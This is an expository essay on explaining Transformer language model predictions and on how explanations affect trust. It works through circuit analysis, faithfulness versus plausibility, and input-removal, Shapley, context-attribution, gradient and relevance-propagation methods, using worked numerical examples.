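# Explaining the predictions of Transformer language models, and what the explanations do to trust

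## How a Transformer predicts the next token, and what counts as explaining it

A Transformer language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all of today's chatbots use it. Anyone who has a copy of such a network can look at every number inside it and still not know why it produced one word rather than another. Researchers have therefore developed several methods of explanation. Some score the input words by how much they mattered, some alter the input until the output changes, some trace the computation inside the network, and some ask the model for its reasons. A common argument for this work is that people need explanations before they can trust the models. Whether the explanations describe what the network did is a separate question from whether the resulting trust is deserved,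 but both depend on what the network computes.

### From the prompt to "Mary"

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", most English speakers would continue with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who chose sentences of this form because the right answer follows a simple rule, which is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause.

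The model does not work on words directly. It works on tokens, which can be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, smaller pieces of words. If each word and the comma make one token, the prompt has 14 tokens, the last of them "to". Training adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities:

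$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $w_k$ is the token at place $k$, and $w_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

The model first looks up each token in a large learned table. The token's row, a list of numbers, is its embedding. GPT-2 small adds a second vector for the token's position, so that the two occurrences of "John" start out different. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote.

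GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each contains an attention block with 12 attention heads, followed by a feed-forward block. The heads do the moving between positions. At the start, the vector at the final "to" contains nothing about Mary, so whatever the prediction owes to the word "Mary" has to arrive through attention. For the current position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including it, a head computes a weight. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formula, which for a single weight comes to

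$$a_{i,j}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d_h$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. The dot product yields a raw score for each position, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds a weighted sum to the stream at position $i$:

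$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

Two more learned matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. A large weight on "Mary" shows where a head took information from, but not what that information was.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector that it adds to the stream. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the block's neurons. In one common interpretation, each neuron detects a pattern in the stream, and the block adds that neuron's vector when the pattern is present.

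After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at "to" into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and what each head and feed-forward block added, the logit for "Mary" is also a sum, with one term for each of these. Much of the work on tracing predictions starts from this fact. However, the network rescales the vector just before the unembedding (layer normalisation), so the terms add up to the logit only if one treats the scale as fixed.

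Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences like the Mary and John one, with random names, places and objects. The correct name got a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The gap averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the correct name's probability averaged 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

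These figures show that "why did the model write Mary?" is more than one question. It may mean "why Mary rather than John?", which the difference between the two logits captures. A head that raises both logits equally does not affect that difference, though it may be essential to explaining why the model produced a name at all. To turn probabilities into text, a program can take the most probable token each time, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, a token at 49% turns up in about half of the runs. The network's computation explains the 49% but not the result of any particular draw.

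### One token, one answer, the whole model

After the model produces "Mary", the program appends the token to the prompt and runs the network again. A long answer consists of hundreds of such predictions, each of which depends on the ones before. An explanation of the hundredth token may correctly point to the ninety-ninth, but that is little help to someone who wants to know why the answer recommends one drug over another. To explain an answer, we have to choose what to treat as the output: the probability of the full text, one decisive word, or the claim it makes. Different choices can produce different explanations of the same answer.

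Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, draw the standard line between local explanation, which concerns the output for one specific input, and global explanation, which concerns how the model works overall. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, put the local kind into a formula. Call the model $f$ and the prompt $x$. A local explanation is a simpler function $g$ that behaves like $f$ on inputs close to $x$, and one finds it by solving

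$$\arg\min_{g}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g;\mathcal{N}_x)+\lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

The first term measures how far $g$ departs from $f$ in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$ of the prompt, the second penalises complicated explanations, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The formula suits methods that fit a small stand-in model around one input, but it suits other local explanations less well. Atakishiyev and colleagues also count the model's written explanations and reasoning traces as local, and nobody can run text on neighbouring prompts to compare its outputs with the network's.

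The same survey treats "global" and "mechanistic" as near synonyms, and contrasts local explanations, which justify an output, with mechanistic ones, which describe the workings of the entire model. This usage is too loose, because mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal components and steps by which a network computes its outputs, and one can do that for a single output. Ferrando and colleagues class the attribution of a prediction to heads and feed-forward blocks as local explanation. The overview table in *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also labels two mechanistic methods "local": ROME, which edits facts stored in a model, and ACDC, which searches for circuits automatically. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. The circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues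 found behind the Mary and John prompt falls between local and global. It covers a whole class of sentences and can explain why this prompt led to "Mary", but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 small handles arithmetic or French.

Explanations differ in how much of the model's behaviour they cover and, independently, in whether they describe the network's internal workings or only relate its inputs to its outputs.

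### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good, which people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader.

Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an extra component that developers have trained to write explanations, using explanations written by people. On the Mary and John prompt, such a component might well write that John is the giver, so the drink must go to Mary. That explanation would sound just as sensible if the network had arrived at "Mary" by copying the first name in the prompt. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a text classifier bases its decisions partly on the number of commas.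 Most readers would find an accurate report of this absurd, even though it would tell them something very useful about the classifier.

Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Raters don't already know how the model reached its output, or they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that displays a heat-map, a colouring of the input words by supposed importance. The map highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting would have no connection to what the network did. An explanation can therefore help people without being faithful, so an experiment in which users' decisions improve is not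 evidence of faithfulness.

The opposite mistake is to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can usually find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, and that it is useful to know for which models, tasks or inputs a method is faithful enough. They left open how to set that threshold. The stakes vary, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome for a judge who reads it alongside a prediction about reoffending.

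### Trust and what deserves it

Research on trust in machines predates language models. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed decades of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which means following what the system does or recommends. Trust can lead to an intention to rely on the system, and that intention can lead to reliance, but circumstances can intervene at each step. An operator may trust a system but leave it switched off because starting it takes too much effort or there is no time. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, so a study that measures one has not thereby measured the other.

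Lee and See use "trustworthiness" for a system's real capability, and call a person's trust calibrated when it matches that capability. People have both overtrusted and undertrusted automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See add a second requirement, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution also matters for single answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who has 80% confidence in every answer has the right level of trust overall, but that trust doesn't help them spot the wrong answers.

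Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust differently, as users' willingness to adopt an AI system and believe its conclusions. In Lee and See's terms, this mixes an intention with a belief. It is closer to the rival tradition of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The two traditions are compatible. *Trust Us* models the relation between them: people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. A more serious problem with Atakishiyev and colleagues' definition is that it leaves out whether the system merits belief. If trust is measured only this way, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer counts as a success. Lee and See's definition leaves out merit too, but they pair it with a comparison between trust and the system's capability.

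*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes a causal test for whether trust in a model is warranted. On this account, a person always trusts a model to do something in particular, such as be correct or not discriminate, which the paper calls a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model better or worse at keeping the contract would, at least in principle, change the trust. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished, making the model worse without changing the interface would leave that trust the same. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. This makes the causal test stricter than calibration, which a person can achieve by luck. Trust also requires a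 risk on this account. Nobody loses anything if GPT-2 small fails to predict "Mary", so the question of trusting it with that sentence hardly arises.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use the test to argue that an explanation should increase trust in a model that meets the contract and increase distrust in one that does not, rather than raise trust in general. They give the example of a model that chooses between two options and is right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the model is mostly right about one group of loan applicants and mostly wrong about another, users can reasonably trust it more on the first group, although its overall accuracy is unchanged.

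The question is then whether a method of explanation can raise trust only in the answers that deserve it. Faithfulness alone does not guarantee this, and the imaginary heat-map suggests that it may not be strictly necessary either, because that system's highlights follow correctness and trust based on them would pass the causal test. But the system's designer would have to know in advance which answers are wrong, and could then simply tell the users. When nobody knows, a reader has to judge an answer by the reasoning behind it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues set two conditions for this kind of trust. The reader must understand how the model really reached its output, and that process must match the reader's own idea of sound reasoning. Everyone has such an idea for the Mary and John example, but a patient who reads a perfectly faithful account of how a model chose between two drugs will often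 have none.

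## Attribution by removing or replacing parts of the input

A simple way to find out whether a word in the prompt mattered is to remove it, run the model again and see how the output changes. Several explanation methods use this idea to produce an attribution, which is a score for each part of the input that measures how much it contributed to a prediction. Most of them need only the prompts and the model's output probabilities, so they also work on models whose internals are secret. But the scores depend on which output probability the user chooses to explain.

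### Choosing the target

For the Mary and John prompt, the target can be the logit of "Mary" or the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the final "to" raises both logits equally, it scores above zero on the first target and zero on the second. If removing the second "John" lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and raises the logit of "John" by 2, the second "John" scores 1 on the first target and 3 on the second. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains the logit of "Mary", and the second explains how far it exceeds the logit of "John".

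Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this kind of comparison to language models. They explain why a model predicted a token $y_t$ instead of an alternative $y_f$, which they call the foil. If $q$ is the model's output for a token and $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt without token $i$, the contrastive score of token $i$ is

$$S^*(x_i)=\big[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_t\mid x_{\neg i})\big]-\big[q(y_f\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

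The main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attributions tend to put the most weight on "from", because it requires a verb ending in "-ing" to follow. That rules out most of the vocabulary but leaves "crying" and "walking" possible. When "barking" is compared with "crying" as the foil, "dog" gets the highest score, and when the foil is "walking", "stop" does.

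Yin and Neubig also had ten graduate students in machine learning guess which of two tokens GPT-2 preferred, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with ordinary deletion scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. The students called the contrastive scores useful in 65% of cases and the ordinary ones in 47%. Contrastive scores thus raised perceived usefulness by 18 percentage points over ordinary ones, but accuracy by only 1.5 points.

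An answer of several sentences needs a different target. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that the model would generate the same response again. To explain one statement within a response, it uses the probability of that statement given the prompt and everything the model wrote before it.

This target has two side effects. It concerns the exact wording, so a passage can get a high score because removing it would change the phrasing, even if the claim stayed the same. And because the earlier text stays fixed, the scores leave out influence that passes through that text. Suppose a model's first sentence repeats a patient's penicillin allergy from the prompt and its third sentence recommends a different antibiotic. Removing the allergy from the prompt may hardly affect the third sentence, since the first still mentions it. *Explaining the Reasoning of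 Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes a remedy called CAGE, which scores the influence of each token on every later one, including the tokens the model generated, and adds up the influence along all paths from the prompt to the answer.

### Deleting one word at a time

Once we have a target $f$, the simplest attribution is the leave-one-out score, $f(x)-f(x_{\neg i})$. A prompt of $n$ parts needs one run on the full prompt and $n$ more, each with a different part removed.

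In an example with invented numbers, let the score be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and consider only two cues, the word "Mary" and the repeated "John". The score is 0 with neither cue, 1 with "Mary" alone, 0 with the repeated "John" alone, and 3 with both. Deleting "Mary" from the full prompt lowers the score from 3 to 0, so "Mary" gets an attribution of 3. Deleting the repeated "John" lowers it from 3 to 1, so the repeated "John" gets an attribution of 2. The attributions sum to 5, although the two cues together raise the score by only 3.

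This is because 2 of the 3 points appear only when both cues are present. Removing either cue removes those 2 points, so leave-one-out counts them twice. Redundant cues are undercounted instead. If two sentences in a prompt both mention the allergy and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of 0. Leave-one-out scores accurately measure the effect of removing a single part, but they are not shares of the credit.

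### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that removes many words at once. It represents each altered prompt $z$ as a list $z'$ of ones and zeros that record which words are still present. It draws a large number of these altered prompts at random (5,000 in one of the paper's timings) and runs the model on each. Every altered prompt then gets a weight according to how close it is to the original:

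$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as more words go missing. Finally LIME looks for a linear function $g$ that predicts the model's outputs from the ones and zeros:

$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

This has the same two parts as the general formula for local explanation. For text, the penalty $\Omega$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ words, so the reader sees a short list. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

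The example has only four possible prompts. Suppose that each missing cue halves a prompt's weight, and that $g$ has a constant term and can use both cues. The best fit then gives "Mary" a score of 2.33 and the repeated "John" a score of 1.33. If all four prompts have equal weight, the scores are 2 and 1. If the weight falls very steeply with each missing cue, they approach the leave-one-out scores of 3 and 2. The explanation therefore depends partly on the user's choice of $\sigma$.

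LIME's original version for text also keeps or removes all occurrences of a word together, so it would remove both occurrences of "John" at once. Using it on this prompt requires giving each occurrence its own 1 (present) or 0 (absent).

Despite this, LIME can show that a model deserves less trust than its accuracy suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

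### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The players here are the parts of the prompt. If $F$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $f(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are present, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The formula averages what part $i$ adds over every order of adding the parts to an empty prompt. Two cues have two possible orders. If "Mary" comes first, it adds 1 and the repeated "John" then adds 2. If the repeated "John" comes first, it adds 0 and "Mary" then adds 3. On average, "Mary" adds 2 and the repeated "John" adds 1, which sum to 3.

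| Method | "Mary" | Repeated "John" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one cue at a time | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing cue | 2.33 | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among explanations that add up one score per part, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus the baseline for an empty input must sum to the model's output. A part missing from the input must get a score of 0. If a model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, that part's score must not fall. LIME with its usual weights breaks the first or third condition. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the resulting family of methods SHAP. In the example, those weights force the linear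 function to give exactly 0 for the empty prompt and 3 for the full one, and the best-fitting scores under that constraint are again 2 and 1.

The proof shows that Shapley values are the only scores with these properties, but not that they reflect how the network works. In the example, "Mary" contributes 1 on its own, the repeated "John" contributes 0, and the two together contribute another 2, which Shapley values split evenly. The even split is a convention about fairness and need not correspond to anything in the network.

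### Costs and faults

Exact Shapley values for an input require a run for each of the $2^n$ subsets of its $n$ parts. This is feasible for the 14 tokens of the Mary and John prompt, which need 16,384 runs, but not for an article of 98 sentences, which would need about $3\times10^{29}$. In practice, programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

Sampling makes the scores uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, because it gives less weight to samples far from the original input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputed that and demonstrated sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook. A user who runs LIME once sees only a list of coefficients, which does not show this uncertainty.

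Language models add a second source of randomness, because a model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same shortened prompt. *llmSHAP* (2025) stores the answer to each subset of the prompt and reuses it, so that the mathematical guarantees hold for the stored answers. It also analyses an approximation that reduces computation by sliding a window along the prompt. With this approximation, the scores are not guaranteed to sum to the output, and two parts that contribute equally can get different scores.

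Altered prompts can also be unnatural. Removing "Mary" leaves "When and John went to the store", which is unlike almost anything in the training data. If the output changes, part of the change may come from the broken grammar rather than the loss of the name. Yin and Neubig set the word's vector to zero, and others substitute a special mask token, but these inputs are no more natural. Lundberg and Lee's definition would handle this better, since it averages the model's output over the values that a missing part could take, given the parts that remain. But they usually approximate that average by assuming that the parts of the input are independent, which is false for the words of a sentence.

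The last fault is that a single score per word can't show how words work together, and more computation doesn't fix it. Suppose a second model scores 2 with "Mary" alone, 1 with the repeated "John" alone and 3 with both. Its Shapley values are also 2 and 1, so a reader can't tell from them that the repeated "John" raises the score by itself in this model but did nothing without "Mary" in the first. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a natural example, the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive. But removing "never" makes the model's verdict negative, so the credit belongs to the two words together.

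### Finding the passages behind an answer

When the prompt contains whole documents, single words are usually too small a unit. Someone who gives a chatbot ten articles and asks a question wants to know which passages the answer came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the term context attribution for finding the passage that caused the model to generate a statement. They distinguish this from ordinary citation, which points to a passage that supports the statement. If the model misreads a sentence, no passage supports the resulting claim, but context attribution can still identify the misread sentence.

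Their method, ContextCite, treats each sentence of the context as one part. It removes a random subset of the sentences, records the probability $p$ of the original response, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits a linear function, as LIME does, but weights all samples equally. The function predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ rather than $p$, because a linear function can give values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. One of their examples has a context of 98 sentences, and so 98 scores to estimate, but uses only 32 runs. This works because usually only a handful of sentences matter to any one statement, and the fitting procedure, LASSO, favours solutions in which most scores are zero.

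With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. When someone had planted a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only the sentences ContextCite ranked highest than when given the entire context.

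In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) later compared four methods on three models and the same three datasets. They removed random sets of passages and measured how well the summed scores predicted the order of the resulting probabilities, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect. ContextCite reached 0.77 to 0.97, and AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation, reached 0.75 to 0.94.

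The other two methods did worse. *TracLLM* (2025), a search method for very long contexts, scored 0.64 to 0.82. *TokenShapley* (2025), which uses a retrieval model to help compute Shapley values for single tokens, scored only 0.11 to 0.56, although its paper reported accuracy gains of 11 to 23% on two datasets.

This measure favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to almost exactly the quantity being measured. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked passages were sufficient and necessary for a correct answer to cybersecurity questions. TracLLM came first in seven of nine comparisons on that test. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the target, just as the scores do. ContextCite is better at predicting the probability of a particular wording, while TracLLM is better at finding the passages needed for a correct answer.

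In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of runs by using earlier results to choose each subset, instead of choosing at random. They report up to 30% fewer runs at equal or better quality.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of model runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt. They replace deletion with a weight between 0 and 1 that gradually removes a token from every head's attention. They measure how the output responds when all these weights vary together in random directions, and infer each token's effect from the responses. The number of runs needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, and they prove that no method with the same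 kind of access can use fewer runs by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee depends on an assumption they call stability, which requires the combined effects of many tokens to shrink quickly enough, however long the prompt is. The evidence for this assumption is thin so far. Their experiment used one prompt with 12 short passages and a model of about one billion parameters, and they directly computed the score of the one passage that contained the answer. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept and say that plain deletion may be faster for 12 passages. The method also needs access to the network's gradients, which users of most commercial models don't have.

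### Scores for combinations

ContextCite's linear function assumes that the effects of sentences add together. Trinh and colleagues found that its correlation was lowest on HotpotQA. One would expect the assumption to fail there, because HotpotQA's questions require facts from several documents.

SPEX drops the assumption and gives scores to combinations of parts. In the invented example, the score can be written as $m+2mj$, where $m$ and $j$ are 1 if "Mary" and the repeated "John" are present and 0 otherwise. The first term is for "Mary" and the second is for the pair. The other model with the same Shapley values would have the score $2m+j$, so this form distinguishes the two. SPEX uses a related expansion, a Fourier transform over subsets. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ possible terms, but Kang and colleagues observed that only a few are large. They choose which words to mask using an error-correcting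 code, a technique from telecommunications that lets them identify the large terms without testing each one. SPEX can handle around 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods for interactions could handle only about 20.

This method needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a prompt of 100 parts. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too, a pattern that gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, are good at finding. ProxySPEX trains the trees to predict the model's outputs on masked prompts, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. On four datasets, it predicted the outputs roughly 15 to 25% better than a linear function. Its tests still used some 1,300 to 5,300 runs for a prompt of 100 parts, many times what ContextCite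 needs, so the extra runs are hard to justify for a routine question.

It is also unclear how well people can use such scores. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's combinations on HotpotQA agreed with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked sentences without grouping them into combinations, so the agreement does not establish that the combinations make sense to people. It adds that the method's tests cover only a handful of datasets.

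### When the model could have answered without the passage

A passage can be redundant even if nothing else in the prompt repeats it, because the model may have learned the same fact in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage that correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model also learned this fact in training, removing the passage barely changes the output, so the passage gets a low score even though it is the evidence a user would want to check.

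To test this, they trained three models further on one set of cybersecurity texts and held back a second set. They then asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from either set. Each method ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They also adapted the four methods to label each passage as either new to the model or already in its weights. None did noticeably better than a coin toss, and the best result was 52%.

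Trinh and colleagues conclude that the attributions are unfaithful. That seems too strong for scores meant only to measure the effect of removing text, since removing the passage had little effect. But the criticism applies to anyone who takes a low score to mean that a passage is irrelevant, or who discards low-scoring passages before a person checks the answer.

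## Attribution by gradients, and how attributions are tested

Methods that remove tokens have to run the model again for every altered prompt. Anyone with access to the model's weights can instead calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each token, which takes less computation because one calculation covers the whole prompt. The resulting scores are harder to interpret than the effect of a deletion, so researchers have had to find ways to test whether the scores reflect what the model does.

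### Gradients

A token enters GPT-2 small as an embedding of 768 numbers. The gradient of the logit for "Mary" with respect to that embedding also has 768 numbers. Each is a partial derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as one number in the embedding changes and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients during training, finds the gradients for all 14 tokens in one backward pass from the logit to the input.

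To get one score per token, some users take the length of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes but can't tell them whether the token raised or lowered it. Others use gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_d x_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,d}}$$

This estimates how far the target $f$ would fall if the embedding of token $i$ shrank to zero. It assumes that the derivatives stay constant as the embedding shrinks, which is generally not true in a neural network.

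The function $f(x,y)=xy$ at $x=1$, $y=2$ shows the difficulty. The derivatives are 2 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, so gradient times input gives $1\times2=2$ and $2\times1=2$. The scores sum to 4, although the output is 2. Leave-one-out scores double-count in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues list further faults. An input of zero always gets a score of zero, even if that zero matters. The scores also depend on where the input's scale starts. If we replace $x$ by $u=x+1$ and the function $xy$ by $(u-1)y$, every output stays the same, but the score of the first input rises from 2 to 4. The scores can also miss an input's effect when the output saturates. Suppose an output rises in step with an input until the input reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that would vanish without it.

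### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the derivatives along a straight path to the actual input $x$ from a reference input $x'$, called the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

For $f=xy$ and a baseline of zero, the path runs through the points $(\alpha,2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and the derivative with respect to $y$ is $\alpha$, which averages one half. Multiplying these averages by the distances 1 and 2 gives scores of 1 and 1, which sum to the output of 2. The scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the saturated example, the derivative is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the input gets a score of 1, which is the whole output.

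The earlier example with "Mary" and the repeated "John" fits the same pattern. If we treat "absent" and "present" as the ends of a continuous scale, gradient times input gives scores of 3 and 2, the same as deletion. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 2 and 1, which are the Shapley values.

These scores depend on the baseline. With $(1,0)$ as the baseline for $f=xy$, the output still starts at 0, but $x$ never changes along the path, so $x$ gets a score of 0 and $y$ gets 2. Both sets of scores are complete. The second set describes the effect of raising $y$ when $x$ is already 1.

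No embedding obviously stands for "no word". Users often choose a vector of zeros or the embedding of a padding token, and Zhao and colleagues report that there is no settled criterion for the choice. They add that a straight path suits text badly because tokens are discrete and most points between two embeddings correspond to no token, so the method averages the model's response to inputs that the model never receives. The method also takes more computation, because a program has to approximate the integral by computing gradients at several points along the path.

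### Passing the logit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. Each neuron passes the relevance it has received to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron's value of 8 consists of 6 from one input and 2 from another, and the neuron has received a relevance of 4, the inputs get 3 and 1. In symbols,

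$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where $z_j$ is the value of neuron $j$, $x_iW_{ij}$ is the part of it that came from input $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

LRP began as a method for image classifiers, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score the attention heads of a Transformer. But *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) explains that three operations in a Transformer don't fit LRP's standard rules.

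When two quantities that both depend on the input are multiplied, such as an attention weight and the vector it applies to, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. If $f=xy=2$, then $x$ and $y$ each get 1, the same as with integrated gradients from zero.

Softmax is harder to handle because it produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output comes from no particular input. AttnLRP assigns that part to a constant term. As a result, the tokens' scores don't have to sum exactly to the logit.

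Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so the usual linear approximation assigns almost nothing to the input. Ali and colleagues showed in 2022 that about 99% of the relevance can disappear this way. They fixed this by treating the divisor as a constant and passing the relevance straight through. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from a more general principle.

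Ali and colleagues' version of LRP, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed too. If a head at the final "to" copies information from "Mary", CP-LRP passes relevance only through the copied content. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance through the attention weight, so it can also assign relevance to tokens that caused the head to attend to "Mary", which may include the repeated "John".

AttnLRP also produces scores for neurons. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues used the scores to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. They switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets. The model then placed ice bears in "the candy store". Changing these neurons can therefore steer the output, but because both changed at once, the experiment doesn't isolate what the cold neuron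 contributed to "Arctic".

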